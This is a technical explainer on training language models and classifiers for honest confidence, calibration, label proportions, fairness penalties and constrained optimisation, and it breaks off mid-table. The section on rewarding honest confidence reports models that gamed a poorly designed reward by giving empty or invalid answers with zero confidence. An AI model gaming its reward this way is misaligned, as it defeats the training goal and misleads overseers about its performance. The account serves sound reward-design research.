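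Instruction-tuned models differ from their base models in many ways, so the cleanest evidence comes from comparing models within one family. The researchers compared the base model Mistral-7B with a version that other developers had trained on example answers, and with a third version trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairwise comparisons without a separate reward model. The version trained only on examples, using cross-entropy, was still fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated.

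The calibration failure with chains of thought is milder than it sounds. Base models that reasoned about school mathematics were underconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 chains reach the correct answer and the other 20 scatter over different wrong ones. The most common answer is right, but its confidence is only 60%, and if this happens on every question, the calibration error is 0.40. Yet 60% is exactly the chance that an answer picked at random from the 50 is right, so it is too low only as a measure of confidence in the majority vote.

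To test the proposed mechanism more directly, the researchers gave five sizes of Qwen2.5 a small add-on, trained to predict from the question alone which answers the model would give. The models were well calibrated where the add-on predicted their answers well. Both prediction and calibration were poor for chains of thought and for sentence answers from the smallest model. The check doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so an overseer could use it to guess where a base model's confidence is trustworthy before anyone has graded its answers.

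### Rewarding honest confidence

Sampling 50 answers to every question is expensive. It is cheaper to have the model state its confidence, but the usual reward for correctness gives it no reason to do so honestly, since a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier term to the reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

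$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

For an answer with probability p of being correct, the Brier term makes q = p the best confidence to state. But a model also chooses its answers, and it could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong with a confidence of 0%. The correctness term prevents this. With an honest q, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2,$$

which rises with p, so the answer most likely to be correct pays best. The next table compares this with two alternatives, assuming honest confidence in each case.

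| Chance that the answer is correct | Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | Brier alone | Correctness + log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| 90% | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.57 |

With the Brier term alone, an answer that is certain to be wrong scores better than any uncertain one. When the log score is combined with the reward for correctness, an answer that is certain to be wrong still scores better than any uncertain answer with less than about a 65% chance of being correct, because the log score's penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues show that any proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score if, at every stated confidence, its penalty for a right answer exceeds its penalty for a wrong one by no more than the reward for correctness.

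Training experiments confirmed both failures. A model rewarded with the Brier term alone learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its accuracy and ECE both fell to zero. In a guessing game with five options and very little evidence, a model trained with the log version learned to give an invalid answer nearly every time, while the RLCR model guessed correctly 34% of the time with an ECE of 0.02. On ordinary questions, the log version did not collapse and was only slightly less accurate than RLCR.

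RLCR gives a model only a weak incentive to get better at very hard questions. The reward is p² rather than p, where p is the chance of a correct answer, so raising that chance from 5% to 15% adds 0.02 to the reward instead of 0.10.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer requires facts from two paragraphs. The researchers deleted one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to expose the model to different degrees of uncertainty. They then tested it on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present. Training on correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.37, while RLCR gave 62.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.03.

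The reward affected calibration more than the instruction to think about uncertainty did. The correctness-trained model had an expected calibration error of 0.34 even when it wrote an analysis of its doubts before stating its confidence, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without that analysis.

A Brier loss does not require reinforcement learning. If the model states its confidence as one token from a fixed list, such as 0% to 100%, a developer can average the Brier score over the list, weighting each token by its current probability, and train the model to lower that average directly. ConfTuner uses a tokenised Brier score of this kind. Training only the confidence statement removes the incentive to answer badly. Damani and colleagues tried something similar within reinforcement learning by applying the Brier reward only to the analysis and confidence of the correctness-trained model.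 Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, so most of the gain in calibration did not depend on training the answers at the same time.

### Does the choice of scoring rule matter?

All strictly proper scoring rules have the same optimum, but a model is trained on rewards for a handful of sampled forecasts rather than on the expected score, and these rewards differ from rule to rule. If an event happens, under the log score a forecast of 10% scores 1.61 higher than one of 2%, and a forecast of 80% scores 0.29 higher than one of 60%. Under the Brier score, the differences are 0.15 and 0.12. Training with the log score therefore concentrates on correcting confident mistakes, while training with the Brier score gives the two improvements nearly equal weight.

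Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five scoring rules on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained it on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, giving it only articles from before a cutoff date, and tested it on 965 others. The five rules were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two "beta" scores. The spherical score is bounded, like the Brier score. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to errors near 50%. *Ranking* in the table is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

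| Training score | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score | ECE | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | −0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | −0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Log training gave the better log score and ECE, and Brier training gave the better Brier score and ranking. Most of these margins are too small to trust. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds each, log training had the better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662) and the ranking scores were identical at 0.7395. Log training still had the lower average ECE (0.043 against 0.066), although its worst run had a higher ECE than the best Brier run. The poor result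 for Beta(8,8) comes from a single run.

According to a statistical model of the errors, the largest part of the improvement under every scoring rule came from correcting systematic bias. About 28% of the events happened, and training shifted many forecasts towards lower probabilities. For the Brier-trained model, reducing bias improved the Brier score by 5.8% of its original value, and better use of information improved it by 3.7%. For the log-trained model, these figures were 6.1% and 1.3%, and less random variation between forecasts added another 2.6%.

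Both groups of researchers removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation and kept the subtraction of the group's mean reward. That division can undo the effect of a proper scoring rule. Consider many questions where the true chance is 30%, and suppose the model samples two forecasts for each, 30% and 0%. When the event does not happen, the forecast of 0% has the better Brier score by 0.09, and when it happens, the forecast of 30% is better by 0.51. On average, 30% is better by 0.3 × 0.51 − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09. But dividing by the standard deviation turns the two advantages into +1 and −1, however large the margin. The forecast of 0% then gets the +1 on 70% of the questions, so training pushes the model towards 0%.

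### Carrying calibration to unfamiliar questions

The 965 test questions came from the same pipeline as the training questions, and nearly the same share of them resolved to yes (28.5%, against 27.0%), so those results show that the training works on new questions of a familiar kind. Damani and colleagues put RLCR to a harder test. They used it to train a model on HotpotQA, then tested that model on six other datasets. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and MATH-500 is a set of competition math problems. Ranking here is the chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

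| Dataset | RLCR accuracy | ECE after correctness training | ECE after RLCR | RLCR ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

On the unfamiliar datasets, average ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.21. This is weak evidence of generalisation, because a model that gave the same answers and always stated 50% confidence would have averaged 0.23. The ranking score is better evidence. It averaged 0.68 on the unfamiliar datasets, almost the same as the 0.69 on HotpotQA, while the correctness-trained model scored 0.50, no better than chance. So RLCR taught the model something about telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and most of that carried over. The level of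 its confidence carried over much less well, since ECE rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 elsewhere.

The size of the calibration error depended less on the subject than on how often the model was right. The error was smallest on the three datasets with accuracy between 40% and 61%, even though two of them cover science and mathematics, which are far from the training questions. It was largest on SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA, where accuracy was 12% and 91%. The model was right so rarely on SimpleQA that its error of 0.34 there must come mainly from too much confidence, and right so often on CommonsenseQA that its error there must come mainly from too little. If all the error on each dataset went in one direction, average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, a difference of only 15 points, while accuracy differed by 79 points.

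A shift in the share of correct answers would produce this pattern. On held-out questions of the kind used in training, 44% of the RLCR model's answers were correct. Suppose certain cues in a question and answer justify 50% confidence on those questions. If the same cues are equally informative on a dataset where 91% of answers are correct, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by about 13, which raises the right confidence to 93%. On a dataset where 12% are correct, the right confidence is 15%. Each correction moves all the confidences on a dataset in the same direction without changing their order, so a model that fails to make it becomes miscalibrated, but its ranking of answers is unaffected.

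The correctness-trained model stated a confidence of 85% to 100% on every dataset. It did better than RLCR on CommonsenseQA because its accuracy there happened to be about 90%.

Training on mathematics carried over less well. RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on five other datasets. But its average Brier score on those five was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50%. Its ranking score fell from 0.67 to 0.60, and on SimpleQA it was 0.52, close to chance. A variant first trained on 500 written analyses of uncertainty was better calibrated but much less accurate on the unfamiliar datasets, partly because it had learned to put arbitrary numbers in the answer field. A one-line warning in the prompt raised its accuracy there from 43.8% to 49.8%.

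RLCR also improved ranking on unfamiliar datasets for two other models trained on HotpotQA. OLMo-2-7B had a ranking score of 0.65 after RLCR, compared with 0.53 after correctness training, and Qwen3-8B had 0.71 compared with 0.62. These models are small, and even the 120-billion-parameter forecaster is an open model, so these results don't show how well the strongest commercial systems of 2026 are calibrated.

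Damani and colleagues found another weakness when they sampled several answers to the same question. If only one answer can be right, the model's confidences in the different answers should add up to at most 100%. The sum was close to 100% on HotpotQA but higher on unfamiliar datasets, so the model was sometimes confident in answers that contradicted each other. One could train against this by asking for several different answers at once, each with a probability, and adding up the RLCR reward over the list. If the model reports its true probability p for each answer, the expected total is the sum of the p² terms, so the best list consists of the answers most likely to be correct.

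### When the judge has to be calibrated

The same problem arises when the probability comes from the overseer. When there is no answer key, a second model can judge each answer, and the probability it gives that the answer is correct can serve as the reward. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested a judge of about 26 billion parameters that their company, FuturixAI, had built. They corrected its probabilities with two parameters fitted to 1,024 marked answers from other models, froze the judge, and used it to train the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics.

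Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as with the answer key (76.9%). Random rewards raised it only to 72.8%. Each result comes from one training run. The experiment measured the judge's calibration, not the trained model's. A calibrated reward does not by itself produce a calibrated model, because it still favours a single top-scoring answer.

The judge stayed fairly well calibrated as the trained model changed, with an ECE of 0.074 over 25,600 answers, though it was slightly too cautious. On the 1,758 problems that the small model mostly failed, it became overconfident, giving an average probability of 28% when 17% of the answers were correct. It could still tell right from wrong answers, with a ranking score of 0.89. RLCR showed the same pattern, also when the share of correct answers had changed. The judge's overconfidence affected the training reward, which averaged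 0.73 for correct answers and 0.41 for wrong ones, compared with 1 and 0 from the answer key. The model trained on these problems with a reward built from the judge's outputs reached 74.1% on MATH-500, against 75.3% with the answer key, but the difference is uncertain because there was only one run of each.

Agnihotri and Kapoor also applied the correction fitted on mathematics to other subjects. ECE was 0.048 on the mathematics answers used for fitting, 0.074 on general knowledge, 0.088 on graduate-level science and 0.142 on computer code. Only 74% of the programs that the judge originally rated more than 90% likely to be correct were correct. The judge reads code without running it, so it can miss a fault that shows up only on an unusual input. Refitting the two parameters on 100 marked programs reduced ECE on code to 0.090.

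## How does a loss computed on a whole group of examples work?

An overseer who cannot label single outputs can still describe a group of them, for example by stating that 30% of the cases are positive. Researchers learned to train on such statements well before modern language models existed, using ordinary predictors that take one input and return a probability. In *learning from label proportions*, the training data come in groups called *bags*, and the overseer gives only the share of positives in each bag. Election officials publish data in this form when they release a district's totals but not individual votes. *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (Applebaum, Dick and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar practice in advertising, where some web browsers now report how many clicks in a group led to a purchase but not which ones.

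### One residual for the whole group

Let a bag hold k examples, let f(x_i) be the model's prediction for example i, and let α be the share that the overseer states. The simplest loss compares α with the mean prediction:

$$L = (\bar p - \alpha)^2, \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(x_i).$$

Training needs the slope of this loss in each parameter θ of the model:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} 2(\bar p - \alpha)\,\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial \theta}.$$

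Every example here has the same residual, 2(p̄ − α), multiplied by that example's own sensitivity to the parameter. With single labels and a squared loss, each example would instead have its own residual, 2(f(x_i) − y_i).

Suppose the overseer states that 30% of ten cases are positive, and the model gives two of them a probability of 90%, six 50% and two 10%. The mean is 50%, so the residual is 0.4 for all ten. If the model computes probabilities from logits, the sensitivity of a prediction f to its logit is f(1 − f), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90% or 10%. Training therefore pushes the logits of the six uncertain cases down almost three times as hard as the others. If those six were instead in a bag of 50 and the other 44 predictions were all 5%, the mean would be about 10%, and the same loss would push the six up.

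Expectation regularisation, an early method of this kind, adds a penalty based on known class shares to ordinary training on a few labelled examples. In *Simple, Robust, Scalable Semi-supervised Learning via Expectation Regularization*, Mann and McCallum penalise the KL divergence between those shares and the model's average predictions on unlabelled data. With two classes, the common residual becomes (p̄ − α)/(p̄(1 − p̄)). For a target of 30%, this is 0.8 at a mean prediction of 50%, compared with 0.4 for the squared loss, and about −29 at a mean of 1%, compared with −0.58. The gradient becomes very large when a class has almost vanished from the predictions, which helps because models trained on few labels often end up giving every input the same label. Mann and McCallum later described a wider family of such methods in *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with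 Weakly Labeled Data* (2010).

### What a share leaves open

The loss is zero whenever the model's average prediction matches the target, and many models meet that condition. One of them predicts 30% for everyone, so a lender who approves only applicants scoring above 50% would approve nobody. The loss is also zero for each of the 120 ways to call three of the ten cases positive, including those that pick three negative cases and so mislabel six. Yu, Choromanski and colleagues (2014) point out in *On Learning from Label Proportions* that if every group is half positive, a model can match every group's proportion and get every label wrong.

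Some of this freedom is useful when the share is itself the goal. A lender told to approve 30% of applicants can use an ordinary accuracy loss to choose which 30%. But a loss on the group's share is not enough for an overseer who wants a model to learn about individuals from shares alone.

Totals from groups with different mixes can reveal how each kind of member behaves. Suppose a district that is 80% urban votes 60% for a measure. Urban and rural voters might both support it at 60%, or their support might differ. A second district, 30% urban, votes 35% in favour. If urban voters behave alike in both districts, and rural voters do too, then 70% of urban voters and 20% of rural voters support the measure. Two districts with the same mix would not have been enough to work this out. In a related result, Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary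 Classifier* that an arbitrary binary classifier's error can't be estimated without bias from one unlabelled set, but can be from two sets with different shares of positives.

Even bags filled at random differ a little by chance, and a model can learn from those differences if the overseer states each bag's actual share. Let b be the average of f(x) − y over all cases and v its variance. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\bar p - \alpha)^2\bigr] = b^2 + \frac{v}{k}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x) - y)^2\bigr] = b^2 + v.$$

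The group loss gives full weight to the average error but only 1/k of the weight to errors that cancel within a bag of k examples. *Learning from Label Proportions and Covariate-shifted Instances* (2024) gives an example in which labels are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model that always predicts 0.5 has an expected loss of 1/12 on single cases and 1/(12k) on bags, so with bags of 100 the group loss understates the single-case loss by a factor of 100.

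A few labels on single cases also help, because they favour some of the 120 labellings over others. Mann and McCallum found gains with as few as one labelled example per class. Another option is to penalise the *entropy* of each prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. Predicting 30% for everyone has an entropy of 0.61 per case, while any labelling made with certainty has an entropy of zero. Giving every case the same label with certainty would also minimise the entropy penalty, but the stated share rules that out. Even together, the share term and the entropy penalty do not determine which three cases are positive.

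### How much can a model learn from shares?

Yu and colleagues first show that a model which matches the shares of enough training bags will also match those of new bags, and that the number of bags needed grows only with the logarithm of their size. They then show how matching a bag's share limits errors on individual cases. If a fraction 1 − η of a bag has the same label, and the predicted share is within ε of the truth, the model labels at least 1 − 2η − ε of the bag correctly. For example, if 95% of a bag has the same label and the predicted share is within two percentage points, the model labels at least 88% of the bag correctly. For a bag that is 30% positive, the guarantee is at most 40%, which is what the worst labelling above achieves.

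Stronger guarantees are possible for random bags. *Easy Learning from Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues, 2023) gives a method that reweights the two possible labels so that the average loss over many bags equals the ordinary loss on single cases. If 30% of all cases are positive and a bag of ten is 40% positive, each case in it counts as 1.3 positives and −0.3 negatives. Applebaum and colleagues found a less noisy version. This version's guarantee depends on the number of bags, not their size, so 100,000 examples in bags of 100 are about as useful as 1,000 individually labelled ones. For some simple problems, no method can have a better rate. *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions* (2025) had already obtained similar results for squared loss.

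The negative weights cause trouble in practice because, with cross-entropy, a model can lower its loss without limit by pushing its predicted probability of "positive" toward 1 for a case with a weight of −0.3 on "negative". Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared eleven methods, including these two, in *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching*. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with random bags of 16, the two unbiased methods reached 33% and 45% accuracy, while plain matching of the mean reached 93.5%. Applebaum and colleagues, who tested only two-class problems, also found plain matching best for small bags, but their own method usually did better with large ones. The formula above suggests that this is because plain matching gives less weight to individual errors as k grows, so a model that cannot represent the truth fits the bag averages at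 the expense of accuracy on single cases.

Ma and colleagues address this by matching more than the mean. In a bag of ten with three positives, 6 of the 90 ordered pairs are both positive, or 6.7%. A model that gives every case a 30% chance predicts 9%, so a loss on pairs penalizes it. If each case did have a 30% chance, other bags would have more positives and the average over bags would be 9%, so the loss does not force false certainty. They extend this to larger sets, up to eight cases at a time on CIFAR-10.

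| Bag size | Random bags, mean only | Random bags, up to eight at a time | Similar images together, mean only | Similar images together, up to eight at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 93.3% | 94.0% |
| 32 | 90.1% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.3% |
| 64 | 75.2% | 84.1% | 86.3% | 89.1% |
| 128 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 72.9% | 75.2% |

Each figure is the best accuracy the runs reached on the test images, so all of them are slightly too high. Models trained only on the shares in bags of 16 or 32 labeled single images well. Larger bags gave lower accuracy, partly because the same images fill fewer of them. At the larger sizes, bags of similar images gave much higher accuracy than random bags, as one would expect if the model learns from differences in shares between bags. The extra terms mattered more in a harder test with 13 types of blood cell grouped by patient. On a score that counts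 rare types as much as common ones, matching the mean reached 29%, and matching sets of up to eight reached 70%.

### Parity and calibration penalties

Developers often have single labels for accuracy and want a distributional property as well. Each training step uses a random *batch* of n examples, so they can add a penalty computed on the whole batch:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda \cdot \text{penalty(batch)}.$$

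The weight λ is fixed here, whereas constrained optimisation adjusts it during training.

A common penalty for demographic parity is the squared difference between two groups' mean scores, (m_A − m_B)². Suppose a batch has 40 applicants from group A with a mean score of 0.60 and 10 from group B with a mean of 0.30. The slope of the penalty is 2 × 0.30/40 = 0.015 for each score in group A and −2 × 0.30/10 = −0.06 for each score in group B. Training therefore lowers group A's scores and raises group B's, and the slope is four times as steep for each member of the smaller group. The penalty uses scores because approvals jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold and have no useful slope, but equal mean scores do not guarantee equal approval rates.

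For calibration, one can use the ECE of the batch. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) also describes an alternative without bins, the *maximum mean calibration error*. If r_i is the model's confidence and c_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its square is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} (c_i - r_i)(c_j - r_j)\,k(r_i, r_j).$$

The *kernel* k measures how similar two confidences are, and is near 1 when they are close and near 0 when they are far apart. A pair of wrong answers at 70% confidence adds 0.49 to the loss, while a pair with one wrong and one right answer subtracts 0.21. If seven of ten answers at 70% are right, the terms sum to zero. The penalty for a confident mistake therefore depends on how the model did on other answers with similar confidence.

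### Comparing whole distributions

Two groups can have the same mean score and be treated very differently. If everyone in group A scores 0.5, while half of group B scores 0 and half scores 1, a penalty on means is zero. *Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, compares the full distributions. It takes samples x from one and y from the other and asks whether samples resemble their own set more than the other set:

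$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, y)].$$

If the similarity of two scores is one minus the distance between them, it averages 1 within group A, 0.5 within group B and 0.5 across the groups, so MMD² is 1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. With many similarity functions (kernels), including this one, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

For a finite list of outcomes, the kernel can be 1 when two outcomes match and 0 otherwise. As Arabi and colleagues explain, MMD² is then the sum of the squared differences between the two distributions' probabilities. If 7% of a model's biographies are about women and the target is 50%, MMD² is 0.43² + 0.43² ≈ 0.37. MMD also has a *witness function*, which shows where the distributions differ. In this example, it is proportional to −0.43 for women and +0.43 for men. Reinforcement learning can use such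 values to score single outputs.

### Why small batches mislead

A batch is only a sample of the population, and a small sample from a fair process rarely looks fair. In 16 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads differs from 50% by 9.8 percentage points on average. A loss based on that gap would penalize a fair process at most steps. The average gap falls to about 5 points with 64 tosses and 1.2 with 1,024.

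Noise that averaged out would only slow training down. The difficulty is that some of it does not. Suppose a model produces an outcome with probability p, the target is q, and the loss is the squared gap between q and the share p̂ among n sampled outputs. Since p̂ has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat p - q)^2\bigr] = (p - q)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

The second term is smallest when p is 0 or 1, so it rewards the model for concentrating on one outcome. Training would settle where the slope of the expected loss is zero, at the share p = (2nq − 1)/(2n − 2), or at p = 0 if that value is negative.

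| Outputs per group | Learned share, target 30% | Learned share, target 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 23.3% | 0% |
| 16 | 28.7% | 2.0% |
| 64 | 29.7% | 4.3% |
| 512 | 30.0% | 4.9% |

When the group has only one output, the squared terms in p cancel and the loss is linear in p, so its optimum is at an extreme, as with single labels. With larger groups, the bias is mild for common outcomes but severe for rare ones. If each group has n outputs, the model learns never to produce an outcome whose target is below 1/(2n).

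The bias is in the opposite direction when the loss uses predicted probabilities instead of sampled outputs. For a random batch, the expected squared gap between the mean score and a fixed target q is the true squared gap plus Var(f)/n, so for the same mean, scores that vary less get a lower penalty. If q is 0.3, a lender that gives 30% of applicants a score of 1 and the rest 0 has the right average, but its expected penalty with batches of 16 is 0.013. The penalty would be zero if every applicant got a score of 0.3.

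When ECE is computed on a small batch, each bin holds few examples. With one example in a bin, the penalty is the absolute gap between a forecast and an outcome, which trains the model to be overconfident. *ESD* (2023) reports training with an ECE penalty on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. The final ECE was 14.6% with batches of 512, 18.1% with 256 and 21.0% with 128, while accuracy stayed at about 68%. These results suggest that small batches make it hard to train on ECE, whereas earlier researchers had blamed the jumps between bins.

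### Running averages and leaving one out

Larger batches reduce all these biases but need more memory. A running average takes less memory. *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (2024) uses one in a method that evens out a model's losses across examples. At each step, the new average is 99% of the old one plus 1% of the current batch's mean. If the model did not change between steps, this average would be as precise as the mean of a batch 199 times as large, but the model does change, so part of the average is out of date.

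The bias in the sampled-output loss has a more exact cure. Expanding the square of p̂ − q produces a product for every pair of outputs, including each output paired with itself, and those self-pairs create the extra term. Dropping them leaves

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} (y_i - q)(y_j - q),$$

whose expected value is exactly (p − q)². In effect, each output is compared with the others and left out of its own comparison. The same correction works for MMD, and Arabi and colleagues use it because counting an output against itself pushes a model towards fewer outcomes.

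The corrected estimate can be negative. With a target of 50%, eight heads in 16 tosses give −0.017 and four heads give +0.05. The estimates average zero for a fair coin, but each one is noisy, so training must average over many steps. No such correction exists for the absolute gap |p − q|, because the expected value of anything computed from n tosses is a polynomial in p, and a polynomial cannot have the sharp corner that |p − q| has at q. Squared penalties are therefore easier to use on small batches. Some calibration losses also have a corrected form. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) shows that its loss has biased slopes when computed directly on a batch, and derives a nearly equivalent loss whose slopes average to those for the full dataset.

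### Which population fills the batch?

No estimator helps if the batch represents the wrong population. A group that makes up 1% of the data is missing from 53% of random batches of 64 examples. *MIFair* (2026) therefore requires batches large enough to include representative samples of every subgroup.

Equal treatment in every batch doesn't guarantee equal treatment overall. Suppose one batch has nine people from group A and one from group B, all with a score of 0.8, and another has one from A and nine from B, all with 0.2. The two groups have the same mean score within each batch, but their overall means are 0.74 for A and 0.26 for B. Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, prove that limits on each batch also hold overall if all batches have the same mix of groups, and they bound how far the overall gap can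 exceed the limit if the mix varies. They also warn that limits on small batches are too strict. In a batch with one person from each group, exact parity would require identical scores, however different the two cases are.

Language model developers have met this problem on a large scale, with a property of the model's internal workings. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and developers want it to use them all about equally. The usual penalty is N Σ f_i P_i, where N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens sent to expert i, and P_i is the average probability the router gives that expert. Training treats the f_i as fixed, so N·f_i acts as a weight on P_i, and the penalty for sending a token to an expert depends on where the other tokens went. If four experts receive 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the tokens, their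 weights are 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4.

Common training software computed f_i on the few texts that one processor handles at a time, often all from one domain. When those texts were all computer code, the router had to spread them evenly over all experts, so none could specialise in code. In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) shared the counts across processors. In a model with 3.4 billion parameters, computing the balance over 512 texts instead of 4 lowered *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 8.167 to 8.038. In a model with 15 billion parameters, a similar change raised accuracy on school mathematics from 48.1% to 54.3%.

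They then tested whether the sample's size or its composition mattered more by computing the balance on a random sample of tokens from all 512 texts, with only as many tokens as four texts contain. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the full set, so nearly all the gain came from sampling the right population. Where too few processors were available, adding up the counts from successive small batches worked almost as well. In a longer run, balancing over 128 texts gave a perplexity of 7.214, the accumulated counts gave 7.199, and balancing over 512 texts at once gave 7.198. Alibaba's Qwen3 models use the whole-batch penalty, according to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026).

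## How does constrained optimisation enforce equal rates between groups?

In constrained optimisation, the developer sets a limit on the gap between the groups' rates, and training finds the weight on the parity penalty that keeps the model within that limit. A developer who simply adds the penalty to the loss has to choose the weight without knowing how large a gap will remain.

Let g₀(θ) be a model's average loss over single cases, where θ stands for its parameters, and let each gᵢ(θ) be the amount by which some group average exceeds its limit. The problem is

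$$\min_\theta\; g_0(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(\theta) \le 0 \;\text{ for } i = 1, \dots, m.$$

A lender who tolerates a gap of two percentage points between two groups' approval rates has two constraints. Group A's rate may exceed group B's by at most 0.02, and B's may exceed A's by at most 0.02.

Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, use the term *rate constraint* for a limit on how often a model makes a given decision on a given set of cases. Their examples include a shop that will send catalogues to 10% of its customers, and a new classifier that may reverse only a few of its predecessor's decisions. Many rate constraints require only counting decisions, not labelling single cases, so a developer can impose them on a large unlabelled dataset.

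Cotter and colleagues prefer limits to penalties because a limit means the same thing after a developer adds more limits, whereas the right weight for one penalty depends on the other penalties. The wording of a limit still matters, because some wordings let a model loosen the constraint. For example, if each group's false positive rate may be at most 125% of the overall rate, a model can loosen the constraint by producing more false positives in every group.

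### A price that rises and falls

The standard method gives each constraint a price λᵢ ≥ 0, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, and combines everything in one function, the *Lagrangian*:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda) = g_0(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i\, g_i(\theta).$$

Researchers describe the training as a game between two players. The first is the ordinary training procedure, which adjusts θ to make the Lagrangian small. The second adjusts the Lagrange multipliers to make it large. If the model violates a constraint, gᵢ is positive, so raising that constraint's multiplier raises the Lagrangian. If the model meets the constraint with room to spare, gᵢ is negative, so lowering the multiplier raises the Lagrangian. In practice, the second player can update each multiplier after every round by adding gᵢ times a step size, then resetting the multiplier to zero if it is negative.

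*Position* (2025) points out that a fixed penalty is the special case in which the step size is zero, so the weight on the constraint never changes. In its example, each fixed weight either left the constraint violated or overshot it and reduced accuracy, while the adjustable weight reached the target for a wide range of step sizes.

### The thresholds behind equal rates

For demographic parity, the result of the game has a simple form. Let q be an applicant's true chance of repaying, and suppose the lender wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible. Approving is wrong with probability 1 − q and refusing is wrong with probability q, so the lender approves when q is above 1/2.

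Now add a price λ on the amount by which group A's approval rate exceeds group B's:

$$\mathcal{L} = P(\text{error}) + \lambda\,\bigl[P(\text{yes} \mid A) - P(\text{yes} \mid B)\bigr].$$

Let p_A and p_B be the groups' shares of all applicants. Among N applicants, one more error raises the error rate by 1/N, while one more approval in group A raises that group's rate by 1/(N·p_A). Each approval in group A therefore carries an extra cost of λ/p_A, measured in errors, and each approval in group B earns a discount of λ/p_B. The lender approves a member of group A when 1 − q + λ/p_A is less than q. Solving this for q, and doing the same for group B, gives

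$$q > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2p_A} \;\text{ in group } A, \qquad q > \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\lambda}{2p_B} \;\text{ in group } B.$$

With groups of equal size and λ = 0.05, the thresholds are 0.55 and 0.45. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) gives the same formula for the most accurate classifier that keeps the gap within a chosen limit.

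For example, suppose the groups are equally large, and the chances of repaying are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B.

| Price λ | Threshold A | Threshold B | Approved in A | Approved in B | Wrong decisions |
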